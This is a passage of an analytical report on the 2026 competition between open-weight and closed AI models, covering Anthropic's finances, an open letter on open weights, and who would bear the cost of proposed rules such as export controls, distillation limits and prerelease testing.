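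July was the first month in which open-weight models accounted for much of the spending as well as the tokens. Vercel attributes the whole increase in spending on open-weight models to the latest ones from Moonshot and Z.ai, which could do work that customers had previously given to closed models. These models cost customers more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's. The four largest frontier companies' share of spending fell to 89%, after seven months at 93% or more, so incumbents do seem to lose sales when the gap in ability narrows. But total spending rose by 37%, so the four companies' revenue through Vercel still grew by about a quarter. Anthropic received 65% of all spending with 30% of the tokens, at 4.4 times the average price of other companies' tokens.

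Anthropic's finances became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts that revenue at $16.8 billion, so the newest models earned over $13 billion in three months. Most of them were so new that no open-weight model could have matched them for long. If an equally good open model had taken a tenth of those sales, a share chosen only for illustration, Anthropic would have lost about $1.3 billion in the quarter. Competition from closed models may matter more. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth that quarter to dislike of some Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

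Anthropic also has little room to cut prices. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the June quarter, a margin of 8% after the cost of training new models. Prices 8% lower would have erased nearly all of that profit at the same sales volume and costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of computing contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Its customers are much less committed, with usage-based sales supplying 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

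Less is known about profits on open models. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) puts the lowest prices in the market below the cost of running the models. If that is right, investors are covering part of the cost, and the price gap may narrow.

### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July alarmed investors and officials in Washington. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers that it accused of copying American models through distillation. Twenty-five companies and other organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

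The signatories acknowledged that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying.

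Google, OpenAI and Amazon did not sign the first version, but all three appear in the final list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), so accounts from the first day that leave Google out are out of date. Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development*.

Most of the companies stood to gain from what they asked for. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that a company's source of income helps predict its position.

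| Signatories | Commercial interest in open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | More models mean more demand for chips |
| Together AI, Baseten, Hugging Face | They host open models for customers |
| Uber, Spotify, DoorDash | Competition makes the AI they buy cheaper |
| Amazon, Microsoft | They rent out computing for open models, but their marketplaces also sell Claude |
| Google, OpenAI | Mixed, since most of the models they sell are closed |

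The list also includes several organisations whose evidence or arguments sceptics rely on, such as Hugging Face, Mozilla, CrowdStrike and Lambert's Interconnects AI. The signatories' interests do not make them wrong, but neither side of this dispute is neutral.

Money alone does not easily explain the dispute, because Google and OpenAI depend on closed models as Anthropic does, yet they signed the letter over the weekend after it came out. Publicity may have been a reason. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) notes that their absence had quickly become the story. Signing also required little of them, because the letter makes requests of policymakers and does not commit any company to publish weights. In August, OpenAI's president was warning about the next open-weight release.

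Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, adds that Anthropic had itself made a similar argument in June, when Washington forced Fable 5 off the market.

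Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement for Anthropic, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He conceded that stopping American businesses from using such models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He also thought it would be useless against his main security worries, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses and a hostile government could train a dangerous model in secret and never publish it.

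### What can be known about the motive

The public evidence is not enough to establish why Anthropic makes the window argument, but people who do not sell closed models also support it. AISI makes a version of it, and in 2024 Seger of Demos made the related case for watching closed developers first. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks and Moonshot weakened its model's hacking ability, though both compete by releasing open models. They would have had little reason to do this if the concern were only a sales pitch for closed models.

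The best evidence of Anthropic's sincerity is that it gave up sales. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April and released a public version, Fable 5, only on 9 June. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of all spending on Vercel's service, or about a fifth of what customers there spent on Anthropic's models. If an unrestricted Mythos had earned the same fifth of Anthropic's total revenue for two months, at the June quarter's rate of $11.6 billion per quarter, it would have brought in roughly $1.5 billion.

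The actual loss was probably smaller. Some of those sales would have replaced sales of other Claude models, and Vercel's customers may not be typical. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, since its filing describes earlier periods when cloud providers would not supply as much as it wanted. The restriction also brought publicity. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports that in April, OpenAI's Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". As a competitor, Altman had his own reasons to say so, but calling a product too dangerous to sell does also advertise how capable it is.

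Enforcing rules also costs companies revenue. Lorica reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of the first half's $16.3 billion. A company that cared only about revenue would have little reason to look for such customers, except that some may have been distilling its models or reselling access, which would hurt its business.

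Anthropic's legal form is supposed to limit the influence of profit. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit in its charter and the interests of people it affects, but the law lets the company decide how to weigh them. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a trust of financially disinterested members that generally chooses a majority of the board. Mowshowitz, who takes the risks of AI very seriously, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

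Amodei also signed a separate appeal, by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, that asks the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow frontier development. Slowing the frontier would delay Anthropic's own products, and would shorten the lag if open-weight developers kept going. But Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, so the company has not yet lost any sales because of the appeal.

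### Who would pay for the proposed rules

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they regulate. It can happen without bad faith, because an incumbent can sincerely favour a rule that burdens its rivals more. The effects of each proposal therefore matter more than the intentions behind it.

Anthropic wants tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei's main reason is military. He fears that an authoritarian government could build models stronger than America's. But he acknowledges that the controls would also make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. Since most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, the controls would lengthen the lag. Much of the harm would fall on Chinese developers, on Nvidia, which would lose sales, and on customers everywhere who want cheap open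 models. If the controls worked, they might also give defenders a longer lead.

Action against large-scale distillation would have a similar effect. Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, so stopping it should leave them further behind. Masnick complains that Anthropic opposes banning open models while trying to ban whatever makes them good. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that critics also find Anthropic an awkward messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

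Commercial and safety motives are especially hard to separate in restrictions on distillation. Fable 5 launched with safeguards on hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation. The first three directly protect people from attacks. The fourth protects Anthropic's investment, and protects the public only indirectly, by slowing the spread of the model's abilities. According to the Stimson Center, AI researchers saw the hidden version of that safeguard as an attempt to hamstring open research. A narrow rule against distillation could cover only operations that use fake accounts or break a contract, but a broad one would also affect start-ups and academics who train small models on the outputs of large ones.

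Mandatory testing before release would apply to open and closed models alike. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Among developers whose models are above the capability threshold, testing would weigh more on smaller companies, because the cost of a test does not shrink with revenue. A hypothetical $10 million test would equal 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $100 million in the same period.

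The standard for passing the test could matter more than the fee. A closed model can pass with its filters on, but a fair test of an open-weight model has to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. The same model could therefore fail as an open release and pass as a closed one. That would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also give closed developers an advantage. Amodei thinks new training methods may make open models safer.

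Testing also has to be international to work, as Amodei himself says. If only the United States required it, American open-weight developers would have to delay their releases while Chinese developers published as before. Attackers would still get a model, and Americans hoping for a domestic alternative would have to wait longer for one.

So far, the burden of regulation has fallen on the leading AI companies, which does not fit a simple story in which they write the rules to suit themselves. According to the Stimson Center, an executive order of 2 June provided for federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The White House's review reportedly leaves out open models. If screening delayed a closed model by 30 days while its open-weight rival came out on schedule, a four-month lag would shrink to three. Export controls also kept Fable and Mythos offline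 for nearly three weeks.

A ban on Chinese models would best fit the claim that the delay mainly protects leading AI companies. In *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 companies, warns that a ban "would be an existential threat to hundreds of companies". Nagle and Yue give a less alarming estimate, that moving every user of an open model to a closed one would have cost users between $350 million and $1.23 billion in total in 2025. Open models' share of use has grown since then, so the cost would now be higher, though a ban on Chinese models alone would leave some open alternatives.

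Some users could also find a cheap closed model. On Vercel's service, DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs about a sixteenth of the average price per token, and OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano about a sixth. Switching from DeepSeek's model to OpenAI's would multiply the price by about 2.7, far less than switching to a frontier model would. A start-up that had built its product around a modified open model would have a harder time, because it would have to redo or abandon that work.

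Criminals would ignore a ban on open models and keep using their copies. The ban would therefore do almost nothing for safety while clearly benefiting the leading AI companies, though the benefit might be smaller than it looks. Axios suggests that restricting open models could make AI more expensive and slow its adoption, which would put pressure on the leading companies' margins too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publicly opposed a ban, and the US government did not impose one.

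### When a motive should lower trust

A company that profits from a claim may still be right. Evidence from AISI, academic tests and actual attacks can support or undermine the window argument, whatever Anthropic earns from it.

When people have to take a company's word that a rival's open-weight model is dangerous, the warning is some evidence, but much weaker than one from a tester with nothing to gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance the model is dangerous. An impartial tester might call 80% of dangerous models dangerous and 10% of safe ones, so its warning would raise that chance to 77%. A tester with something to gain might call 95% of dangerous models dangerous but also 60% of safe ones, so its warning would raise the chance only to 40%.

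Readers should discount a company's claims less when outsiders can repeat the test. Anyone with the hardware can download GLM-5.3 and check Anthropic's claims about the model's safeguards, but outsiders cannot do the same for Anthropic's claims about its own unreleased models. A company also chooses which results to publish, and it has little reason to publicize tests in which a competitor's model gave harmless answers.

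A company's claim deserves more trust when it hurts the company than when it helps. OpenAI has no obvious reason to exaggerate when it reports that its own staff found new jailbreaks in Astra. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in disputing the seriousness of the flaw that led to Fable's withdrawal, so CAISI's view of the safeguards should count for more than Anthropic's.

The same caution applies to companies that promote open models. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that open development "produces stronger defense" as the company launched an alliance of companies to promote open models for security. Nvidia sells the chips that both attackers and defenders would use to run those models, so its claim also needs evidence from real defenders, such as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in.

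### Concentrated power as a cost to safety

If a few companies and government agencies decide who can use advanced AI, they can misuse that power or make mistakes that nobody outside can correct. The Stimson Center argues that any assessment of a restriction should include this danger. It points out that prerelease model reviews and export controls can protect the public, but can also be used to punish a company that displeases the government. It cites Anthropic, which faced export controls a few months after a public clash with the Pentagon over the military use of Claude. The timing shows why people might suspect retaliation, though it doesn't prove it.

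Companies also gain power, because a developer decides which questions its model will answer and which customers may ask them. The Stimson Center worries more about the precedent, which a less scrupulous company could use later, and does not accuse Anthropic of malice. It also argues that restricting open models would hurt poorer countries, because they can adapt those models cheaply to their own languages and needs.

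At Anthropic, just seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to shareholders, through a company they control. Supporters can see this as protection from investors who would trade safety for profit. But it also means outsiders have to rely on those seven people, and on the trust that elects most of the board, to use a powerful technology well.

Amodei replies that the worst concentration of power would be in an authoritarian state, and that open weights do nothing to prevent it. Such a government could use a secret model for surveillance and weapons whether or not its companies also published weaker ones. This is a good argument for limiting what authoritarian governments can build, but a weaker answer to the worry about American companies and agencies, because a lead over China does not restrain them.

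Another reply is that publishing weights spreads power less than it seems to. Training a frontier model still takes enormous computing resources, and four Chinese developers account for all the open-weight use that Vercel counts on its service. Customers who rely on these developers' next releases depend on a handful of companies, much as Anthropic's customers depend on Anthropic. But the developers cannot take back the models they have already published, and many others can host them. Open weights therefore give users a fallback, but no say in what gets built next.

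The closed market is also less stable than one would expect from its revenue shares. Google's share of tokens on Vercel's service fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, and 81% of July's tokens went to models that had not been on the service six months earlier. A company that can lose customers that quickly has less power over them than a monopolist. But this competition gives customers little protection against a government order that applies to every closed developer at once.

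The formula for the value of a delay leaves out the harm from concentration, but its invented cases show how much that harm could matter. In the favourable case, a five-month lag is worth 350 units, so concentration would have to do more than 70 units of harm a month to outweigh it. In the sceptical case, the lag is worth only 5 units, so more than 1 unit of harm a month would make the lag harmful overall.

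The harm from a delay also depends on what causes it. During a natural lag of a few months, users still have older open models and can expect better ones soon, which limits what incumbents can charge or demand. A licensing system or an open-ended ban would remove that expectation and give officials a power they might be reluctant to give up. A fixed delay that ends automatically would reduce this risk, particularly if an independent body had to justify any extension in public.
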